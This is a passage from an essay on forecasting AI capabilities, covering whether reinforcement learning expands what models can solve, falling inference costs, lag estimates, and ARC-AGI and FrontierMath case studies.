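If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens mostly on the hardest problems, the ones a developer would most like the model to learn. A model with a 2% success rate gets at least one success in 15% of groups of eight and 48% of groups of 32. At a success rate of one in 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand groups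 of eight contains a success.

So this kind of training mostly reinforces what the model already does occasionally, which repeated sampling can reveal. This is a reason to expect later models to do routinely what an earlier model could do when amplified.

### Go with and without search

AlphaGo Zero shows how far the training route can go under good conditions. DeepMind's 2017 paper in *Nature* rated the finished program at 5,185 Elo when it searched before each move, and at 3,055 when its network chose moves without searching. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with a large search. In two years, a network without search had nearly reached the same strength. By the Elo formula, it would score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

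But without search, the network still ended 2,130 points below the same network with search, even though it had been trained largely to imitate that search over millions of games. At that gap, the weaker player can expect to win about one game in 200,000. The finished program's play with search would have been a far too optimistic forecast of how a similar network would play without it.

Go also avoids groups in which every attempt fails, because every game has a winner. A language model, however, may fail every attempt at a mathematics problem that is too hard for it.

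### Does training go beyond what sampling finds?

Researchers disagree about whether language models can learn, from rewards alone, to solve problems that were out of their reach before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

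The trained models had become more reliable but narrower. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. This is partly because trained models give less varied answers. Adding randomness to their output helped slightly, but they still fell short of the base models.

Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved only rarely, and for 24 of the problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most typical ones, but Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

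If reinforcement learning worked perfectly within these limits, it would raise pass@1 to the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues tested six versions of the method on new problems of the kind used in training, and all six fell between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points short of that ceiling.

ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer than usual, reached the opposite conclusion. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL claims that prolonged training can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that the evidence comes from tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

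Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond* to test whether training expands the set of high-school mathematics problems a model can solve. They started with 53,682 problems and kept those that had clear whole-number answers, that a small reasoning model failed to solve in 16 attempts, and that a stronger commercial model could solve. They then gave a range of small open models 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem and kept the 181 that at least one model never solved. Each trained model is tested on the problems its own base model failed, so any problem it solves counts as an expansion.

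| Trained model | Training method | Problems its base failed | Share it solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version | reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation from a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
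| Qwen3-8B | distillation from a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

More training let the second version of ProRL solve two more problems than the first. Skywork did better, perhaps because its developers deliberately kept its answers varied during training.

The figures for reinforcement learning are probably too high, because some of the base models' failures were bad luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. With another 1,024 attempts and no training, it would have a 64% chance of solving the problem, and the range of problems it can solve would appear to have expanded. Because the answers are whole numbers, models could also guess some of them correctly. The distilled models are not a fair comparison, because they had different base models and different training, but the difference is too big to be due to luck.

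### Newer evidence

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, corrects for this kind of luck. The study compares 20 published models, including the second version of ProRL, with the models they started from, all of which could already reason at length. It splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the part that comes from answering before the token budget runs out.
- **Reliability** is the part that comes from being right more often after finishing.
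- **Reach** is the part that comes from problems the base model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

The subtraction in the definition of reach removes luck, which should favor the two models equally. On physics problems, with the token limit each model had in training, finishing added an average of 1.7 percentage points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the study's four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only five (3.5%) held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions.

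The gains from finishing are useful to an evaluator because giving a model more tokens can produce much the same gains without training. Yang picked out problems on which the trained models did better than the base models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% on these problems and the base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked in the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, and the base models rose from 38% to 59% when given more tokens. Testing the base models with a higher limit would therefore have predicted most of what training later achieved with a low one.

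The study is a preprint by one person, and eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The main physics set also excluded problems that one of the study's models never solved, which made reach harder to detect, though Yang checked the result on 671 problems without that filter. A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), found a similar result. It looked at 29 grade-school problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

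In some cases, training has clearly expanded what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* used a family of artificial programming puzzles that the base model never fully solved in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all of them. Cai and colleagues got a similar effect on mathematics with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could do, had the teacher write solutions to about 20 of them, trained the model on those solutions, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

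These results conflict less than they seem to, because the training had different material to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no method of this kind can make progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, progress depends on whether a correct answer turns up during training, and training can change that. A model that practices on problems it sometimes solves may get better at slightly harder ones, until it sometimes solves those too and can learn from them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains in pass@128 only when the earlier training has left room for improvement and the practice problems are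 at the edge of the model's competence.

### What the dispute means for a forecast

If reinforcement learning only makes a model succeed more often at tasks it can already do, then sampling a base model many times shows the limits of what models trained from it can do. An evaluator who saw no successes in 10,000 attempts at a task could then expect the next model trained from the same base to fail too. Those failures are much weaker evidence if training can also teach a model to solve tasks that its base model can't.

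Most of the evidence supports the limit for small models, ordinary reinforcement learning and short mathematics problems. The limit is much less certain for the largest models and for long tasks with tools. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has enabled models to do many of METR's tasks that earlier models could not have done with any amount of inference. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and practice over many turns might overcome the limit they found.

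The limit also applies only while the base model stays the same and doesn't learn from a stronger model. A company's next model often has a new base, and training on a stronger model's output clearly expands the range of problems a model can solve. An amplified model's failures are therefore still weak evidence about later models.

The narrowing caused by reinforcement learning can lower a model's score at large k, so many attempts by the finished model may reveal less than many attempts by an earlier version. Companies often don't release those earlier versions, so developers can run this test more easily than outside evaluators.

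### The same result for less money

Even without a more capable model, an expensive result gets cheaper as the cost of inference falls. Epoch AI describes several causes:

- **Smaller models.** Better training, including distillation, lets a small model match an older large one, and each token from a small model takes less computation.
- **Shorter reasoning.** Developers train models to reach the answer in fewer tokens. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.
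- **Better serving software.** In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time. Other methods compress the data that a chip has to store while the model works.
- **Better chips.** Each generation does more operations per dollar.

The savings multiply. If each of the four halved the cost, the same result would cost a sixteenth as much.

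In one example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of selection, however. If a person had to find the right result among 100 attempts, the attempts get cheaper but the person's time doesn't. Training can remove that cost by producing a model that succeeds on the first try.

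### Why the published rates differ so much

Estimates of how much cheaper inference gets each year range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 1,000, mainly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports the same range, based on the cost of running whole benchmarks and reaching a fixed score. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

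Estimates based on the price per token are much higher. An earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues cites Epoch AI's finding that, for models with the same benchmark score, this price fell by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 a year, and fell fastest at the highest scores. Those figures don't account for how many tokens a model uses. If the price per token falls by a factor of 50 but the newer model writes ten times as many tokens, the same task is only five times cheaper. Epoch AI now says that its per-token estimate isn't ideal evidence for this reason, and that it is also unusually vulnerable to models that have seen the test questions or been trained specifically for them.

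Competition accounts for more of the difference. A company without rivals can charge well above its costs, and when a rival appears, the price drops without any technical progress. Prices can fall this way only until the profit margin is gone. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any provider can run and sell, and took the lowest price for each. All the prices were current and for current hardware, so the comparison also excluded improvements in chips.

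| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, earlier analysis | price per token of open models, adjusted for score | about 3–4× |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | cost of reaching a given capability | 5–10× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | cost of a fixed benchmark score | 5–10× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, earlier analysis | price per token of the cheapest open models in each score band | 7–28× |
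| Epoch AI, as cited by Gundlach and colleagues | price per token at a fixed score, all models | 10–1,000× |

The range of 5 to 10 is the best for amplified runs because it reflects the number of tokens as well as their price, and includes every cause of the decline. It may still overstate how fast the cost falls. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in general use, where they can be brittle, and that below some size a model probably cannot be a capable general agent, however its developer trains it.

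How fast a run gets cheaper also depends on how much the model reads and how much it writes. In the earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, the price of the text a model reads fell almost twice as fast as the price of the text it writes. In a long agent run, the model mostly rereads the run's history, so the run may get cheaper faster than a hundred separate attempts at a mathematics problem, where the model mostly writes.

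### From a rate to a date

Let R be the cost premium, which is the cost of the amplified run divided by the cost that counts as ordinary. Let d be the factor by which the cost of a fixed result falls each year. After t years the run costs R/d^t times the ordinary amount. It becomes ordinary when d^t = R, and taking logarithms gives the lag:

t = ln R / ln d

| Cost premium R | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
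|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.7 years | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |

Epoch AI imagines an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, reaching $500 takes almost three years. For someone willing to pay $5,000, the initial price is only a tenfold premium, so the wait is one year at the faster rate or about a year and a half at the slower one.

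Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the premium, an error in R has a limited effect. If the true premium is ten times larger than estimated, the lag grows by one year at d = 10 and by 1.4 years at d = 5. An error in the rate can matter more. With a premium of 10,000, the lag is 8.4 years if prices fall threefold a year and two years if they fall a hundredfold. An evaluator who wants to be ready in time should assume a fast rate.

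These waits and the ones calculated earlier from exchange rates are two estimates of the same event, so adding them or multiplying the rates would be a mistake. Better-trained models are one of the main reasons the cost of a fixed result falls. For 100 times the inference, an exchange rate of 1.4 gave a wait of two years at fivefold annual growth in training compute, and the price trend gives two to three. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but each figure is uncertain enough that it could be a coincidence.

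Some studies measure the lag directly instead of calculating it from a rate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. In hacking, the best open model matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026. Both figures compare models in normal use, so they show how long the best ordinary performance takes to spread. An amplified result exceeds that performance, so cheaper models have further to go to match it.

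Even if a run becomes cheap, there may also not be enough capacity to do many of them. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for agent-style inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. If inference capacity kept growing 4.6 times a year and the models didn't improve, it would take three years to have room for as many of the hundredfold runs as there is for ordinary runs today.

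### Will the extra cost ever go away?

Ord doubts that training will remove the need for long reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. By that estimate, reinforcement learning is a much worse substitute for inference than training as a whole appeared to be from the published exchange rates.

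The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. According to Epoch AI, the first shows the model's score on the AIME competition rising from around 20% to around 80% with 100 times the inference, and the second shows it rising from around 33% to around 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning. The score rose about half as much with training, so a 60-point gain would take about 10,000 times the training, or two successive 100-fold increases.

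Ord concludes that developers have been able to get large gains from reinforcement learning because they started with very little of it, and that further increases on that scale will soon be impractical. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every use more expensive. If Ord is right, a later model may succeed where the present one fails, but still at great expense.

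Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer output, and that harder tasks often need more steps, but it disagrees that the expense will last. Ord's related analysis of rising costs covered only models that were the best available when released, so it could not show how cheap the same performance later became.

Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the horizontal axis and only a few data points. Taken at face value, a gain of 33 points for each hundredfold increase in compute implies a factor of about 4,300 for 60 points, so rounding the slope to a half more than doubles the answer. Methods have also improved. Epoch AI points to a newer form of reinforcement learning whose scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as those of a standard form, though in much smaller experiments.

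Ord and Epoch AI are partly discussing different costs. Ord is concerned with the cost of using the best model available, which could stay high indefinitely as developers take on harder tasks. Epoch AI is concerned with the cost of a fixed result, which can fall quickly at the same time. A preview is about a fixed result, so Epoch AI's reply is more relevant, and its trend doesn't depend on whether the 10,000 figure is right. Ord's argument is still relevant to how the result will become cheap. If reinforcement learning is as inefficient as he thinks, evaluators should expect more of the savings to come from smaller models, software and chips, and less from shorter reasoning.

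### Bigger tasks and bigger premiums

The lag formula gives a sensible answer only if the premium comes from using more inference on the same task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that a run can also cost more because the task is larger, and a larger task would also cost more if a person did it. It proposes measuring inference cost as a share of what a person would charge.

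Redwood Research suggests that a model's cost at first grows in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's would, but that beyond some length, each further gain takes disproportionately more compute. It guesses that where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can do. At that rate, going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks would take three doublings, or 512 times the compute. Because a person's cost would rise only eight times, the model's cost as a share of human cost would rise 64 times.

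A better model extends the range in which cost and task length grow together. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied partly on spending much more relative to human cost. This is an informed guess, since the graphs in its essay use invented data. A reader suggested testing it by comparing the doubling rates of inference costs and time horizons. If costs are doubling faster, the inference cost per hour of human work replaced is rising.

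A forecast can change completely depending on whether a run's cost is compared with the cost of other runs or with the cost of the human work it replaces. Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour, and an ordinary $5 run does a task that would take the person 24 minutes, or $40 worth of work. If a $500 run completes a 40-hour task, it replaces $4,000 worth of work. Both runs then cost 12.5% of what the person would, so the premium is 1 and the expensive result is already as cheap as the ordinary one, relative to human work. The premium would be 100 only if the model needed the $500 for another 24-minute task, which would suggest that the result is two to three years away from ordinary use.

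## Have past expensive results foreshadowed later cheap models?

A few benchmarks now have enough history to compare the calculated lags with the actual ones. A useful case needs an expensive result with a known cost per task and a later model that got about the same score for much less. If a later model scores higher but costs as much, that is progress, but it doesn't confirm that the expensive result foreshadowed what a cheaper model could do.

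The best-documented cases come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the series, tests commercial models on "semi-private" puzzles, which it never publishes but has to send to the companies' servers.

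| Expensive result | Date and cost per task | Later result | Date and cost per task | Lag | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: GPT-4o writing 2,048 programs per puzzle, 43% | June 2024, $80 to $400 | Grok 4 Fast, 48.5% | by November 2025, $0.03 | up to 17 months | yes |
| ARC-AGI-1: o3-preview, 6 samples, 75.7% | December 2024, $26 or $200 | Gemini 3 Pro, 75% | November 2025, $0.49 | 11 months | yes |
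| ARC-AGI-1: o3-preview, 1,024 samples, 87.5% | December 2024, $4,560 or $20,000 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% | December 2025, $11.64 | 12 months | yes |
| The same o3-preview run | as above | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% | February 2026, $0.52 | 14 months | yes |
| ARC-AGI-2: Grok 4 in a search program, 29.4% | September 2025, about $30 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% | February 2026, $0.96 | up to 5 months | yes |
| ARC-AGI-2: Johan Land's multi-model system, 72.9% | February 2026, reportedly about $39 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% | February 2026, $0.96 | under a month | yes |
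| FrontierMath Tier 4: Google's AI co-mathematician, 48% | May 2026, cost not established | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% | September 2026, cost not established | no cheaper match shown | no: corrected problems |
| ARC-AGI-3: GPT-5.6 Sol in NVIDIA's agent software, 85.1% | July 2026, $13 | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | September 2026, $475 | no match: the later run cost more | no: harder games, simpler software |

### Thousands of programs per puzzle

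*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write Python programs to solve puzzles. Software ran each program on the puzzle's example pairs, and GPT-4o then debugged the most promising failures. The examples come with every puzzle, so any user could have checked programs the same way. GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private puzzles by itself and 43% with this method.

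The choice of puzzles can distort such scores. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, a 2020 program solved 39% of the public test puzzles but only 17% of the semi-private ones. Greenblatt's system scored almost the same on both, so he probably hadn't tuned it to the public set.

The cost is less clear. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists $40,000 for the run, which is $400 a puzzle if it covers only the 100 semi-private puzzles and $80 if it also covers the 400 public ones. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), lists Grok 4 Fast, which later matched the result, at $0.031 a puzzle. The cost per puzzle therefore fell by a factor of at least 2,500 in 17 months.

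GPT-4o's success foreshadowed what would become cheap, but extrapolating its capability curve overestimated the cost of going further. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. That is almost 50,000 times as many programs as Greenblatt used with GPT-4o, for a gain of 42 percentage points, or about nine points per tenfold increase. In the same month as that estimate, a new model passed 85% for much less money.

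### The o3-preview runs

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs of an early version of OpenAI's o3, one with six samples per puzzle and one with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI never sold this version, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, so the costs are estimates based on the prices of related models. ARC Prize now estimates $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, while its paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gave $200 and $20,000.

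The first cheaper system to match the smaller run was also amplified. Eric Pang's program, which uses a language model to build a library of small programs, scored 77.1% at about $2.56 a puzzle, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched that score at a fifth of the price, without a surrounding program of that kind.

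ARC Prize calculated that GPT-5.2 Pro's result, one year later, was about 390 times cheaper than the larger run, in a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. At the usual decline of five to ten times a year, that drop would have taken 2.6 to 3.7 years. A forecaster using those rates would have correctly predicted that the result would become cheap, but expected it to take about three times as long.

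This is partly because the larger run used 172 times the compute to gain only 12 points, so a somewhat better model could get those points without most of the extra samples. Better models may remove the need for extra compute much sooner where it raises scores slowly than where it still raises them quickly.

ARC Prize also came close to making a real prediction. In December 2024, it wrote that costs would probably improve dramatically over the next months and years, and advised readers to plan for competition with human work "within a fairly short timeline". Eleven months after that statement, Gemini 3 Pro cost well under the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. However, ARC Prize gave neither a date nor a score, so its forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

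### A preview with almost no notice

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. Jeremy Berman's search program, shown in the table, had Grok 4 write possible rules in English and improve the best ones over several rounds. It scored 29.4% in September 2025. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.1% at $0.96 a puzzle.

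Land's system combined several existing models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it for about a fortieth of its reported cost. This closely fits the idea that an expensive result can preview what a cheaper model will do, but both results came in the same month. Google had almost certainly finished training the cheaper model before anyone saw the expensive result, so nobody could have used that result to predict the model's performance.

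### The FrontierMath ceiling

FrontierMath is a much less convincing case. Astra scored twice as high as Google's AI co-mathematician on Tier 4, the hardest problems. But Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, revised it in June 2026 to fix errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Without a cost per problem for each system, they also can't show that anything became cheaper.

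Earlier, in August 2025, Epoch AI had used repeated runs to estimate how many problems in the three easier tiers the models of the time could solve. Together, the models had solved 57% of them at least once. Further runs were producing fewer and fewer new solutions, so Epoch AI estimated that the models could solve less than 70% of the problems, even with many more runs.

That claim described existing models and would have been a bad forecast for later ones. A model that solves 97.6% of Tier 4 is very unlikely to be limited to 70% on easier problems. Errors in the benchmark may also have lowered the estimate, because a problem with a wrong answer key looks unsolvable no matter how many times a model tries it. Evaluators who infer a ceiling from repeated failures should first check the unsolved tasks for errors.

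### Did anything give warning on ARC-AGI-3?

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A model that finishes a level in 100 moves when a good human player needs 10 gets only 1% for that level, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026.

For months, ordinary runs on ARC-AGI-3 gave almost no sign of the high scores that came later. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%, at a cost of over $10,000 for 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model. Astra scored 62.7% in September.

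The early signs came from scaffolds. One agent that could search its game logs and write code scored 50.2% on the 25 public games in March, before the official launch. Another company, Symbolica (2026), claimed that Opus 4.6 scored 36% on the public games for $1,005 with a scaffold, and 0.25% for $8,900 without it. By the end of July, three agents on the community leaderboard had scored 99% or more.

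Most of these agents cost less than Opus 4.6 did by itself, so an evaluator who had only bought more inference for the plain model would have missed the warning. The agents benefited from being able to keep notes, write code and test ideas about the rules. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* gives a similar comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's test and 85.1% in NVIDIA's software, though the budgets differed.

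The agents' scores were open to doubt for good reasons. Their developers reported the scores themselves, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones and open for anyone to study. ARC Prize scored 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also had researchers build scaffolds around three games and then tried the scaffolds on other public games. One scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The community leaderboard lists no score for any of these agents on the hidden games, which are the ones that count, so there is no documented case of an expensive system's score on those games foreshadowing later results.

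OpenAI provided cleaner evidence in July. ARC Prize's software had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead. The model also wrote only a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but both settings were general features that any customer could use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Chollet considers such settings fair, unlike software made for the benchmark.

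ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September scores for Astra of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with those features. Astra still scored 96.7% with the features when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so the way the software handled memory mattered much more than how long the model thought.

Some of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% may come from a change in the test's instructions. By the time ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it had reworded them to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

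Astra also did not make the earlier results cheaper. Its standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while NVIDIA's agent had spent about $13 on each of the easier public games. However, Astra no longer needed a custom agent. ARC Prize had predicted in its launch paper that companies would build the best general ideas from outside scaffolds into their own models, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning.

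Raising the budget alone would therefore not have predicted later models' results on ARC-AGI-3. Trying better scaffolds as well would have partly predicted them, up to six months ahead, although ARC Prize had warned against treating the agents' scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

### Extending the trend instead

A forecaster can also ignore expensive runs and extend the trend in ordinary scores. In July 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, remarked rather mockingly that extending the trend would have ARC-AGI-3 solved by the end of the year. On one of the two September setups, the benchmark was solved only two months after the article.

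Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a more careful version. They started from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers and the votes give each model an Elo rating. Their forecast has two steps:

Elo = c × (release date) + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b))

The method first fits a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then fits an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues tested it on older models, using only earlier data to predict later scores. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when predicting scores directly from release dates.

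They then forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software problems. They predicted 54% for models in a simple scaffold with at most 50 messages and two million tokens (low elicitation), and 87% for the best public systems (high elicitation). At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

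The high forecast was about seven points too high, an error within the range expected from the older data. Digital Applied's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, at 80.0%. In February 2026, The Decoder reported 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the growth in inference compute, but this one was too high.

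Flaws in the benchmark may explain the shortfall. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code for every problem might still score only 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. So we can't tell how much of the seven-point error came from the benchmark rather than the models.

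The low forecast of 54% is harder to judge. It looks too low next to scores near 80%, but companies choose their own scaffolds for those scores. Checking it properly would require running early-2026 models in the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used.

They also used their two curves to forecast how long ordinary use would lag behind the best public systems. They expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-bench around March 2026 and the simple scaffold to do so in January 2028, 22 months later. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the gap was only six months. The 95% interval for the March 2026 date was wide, though, running from October 2025 to September 2027.

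Unlike an amplified run, a trend gives a date as well as a score, but it is only useful for prediction if scores have already started to change. On ARC-AGI-3, the best scores went from 0.5% in March to 0.43% for the next OpenAI model, and no curve fitted to those numbers would have predicted 62.7%. The agents' scores at least suggested that the games were within reach, so the two methods are more useful together than either is alone.

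### Why the matches are weak evidence

When most benchmark scores are rising quickly, some later model will match almost any expensive result, so the table's six cheaper matches are weak evidence that expensive results foreshadow what cheaper models will do.

Suppose a cheap match arrives within 18 months in 95% of cases if expensive runs are good previews, and that general progress would produce one in 85% of cases even if they aren't. Each match then multiplies the odds that the runs are good previews by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. Six independent matches would only about double the odds, and these six aren't independent, since three involve Gemini 3.1 Pro and five involve models from the same few months.

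Hindsight also affects which cases are in the table. ARC-AGI is well represented because ARC Prize publishes costs, and the benchmark's first two versions are famous partly because models later solved them. Expensive results that nobody ever matched cheaply attract less attention. The measured fall in cost also depends on which later result is chosen as the match. For the larger o3-preview run, an optimist can cite a 390-fold fall in 12 months or an almost 9,000-fold fall in 14.

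Training on similar tasks is a further problem. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies, deliberately or not, trained their models on many ARC-like puzzles. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colors ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colors. Companies can produce millions of training examples by having a model invent puzzles and then train on its successes. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles.

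Special training is one way ARC puzzles could become cheap to solve, so it matters less if the forecast was only about the puzzles. But if the puzzles were meant to represent reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the later scores may overstate how much cheaper such reasoning has become. Developers also have little reason to train specially for tasks that aren't famous benchmarks, so the cost of those tasks may fall much more slowly.

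### A fair test

A better test would record the predictions before the later models exist and compare them with what a forecaster could have said without the expensive runs. It could work like this:

1. The evaluators write several hundred new tasks, have people confirm that each one is solvable and correctly marked, and keep them private.
2. They run an open model on their own computers, so that no company sees the tasks. They use fixed budgets of, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times ordinary use, with more than one scaffold.
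3. For each task, they publish the probability that a later model will solve it in one attempt for under $1 by a certain date. They can publish these under code numbers to keep the tasks secret.
4. Other forecasters make predictions for the same tasks from the trend in ordinary scores and from the model's cheap runs alone.
5. When the date arrives, the evaluators test every model that meets rules they set at the start, with the same scaffold and verifier, and publish all the results.

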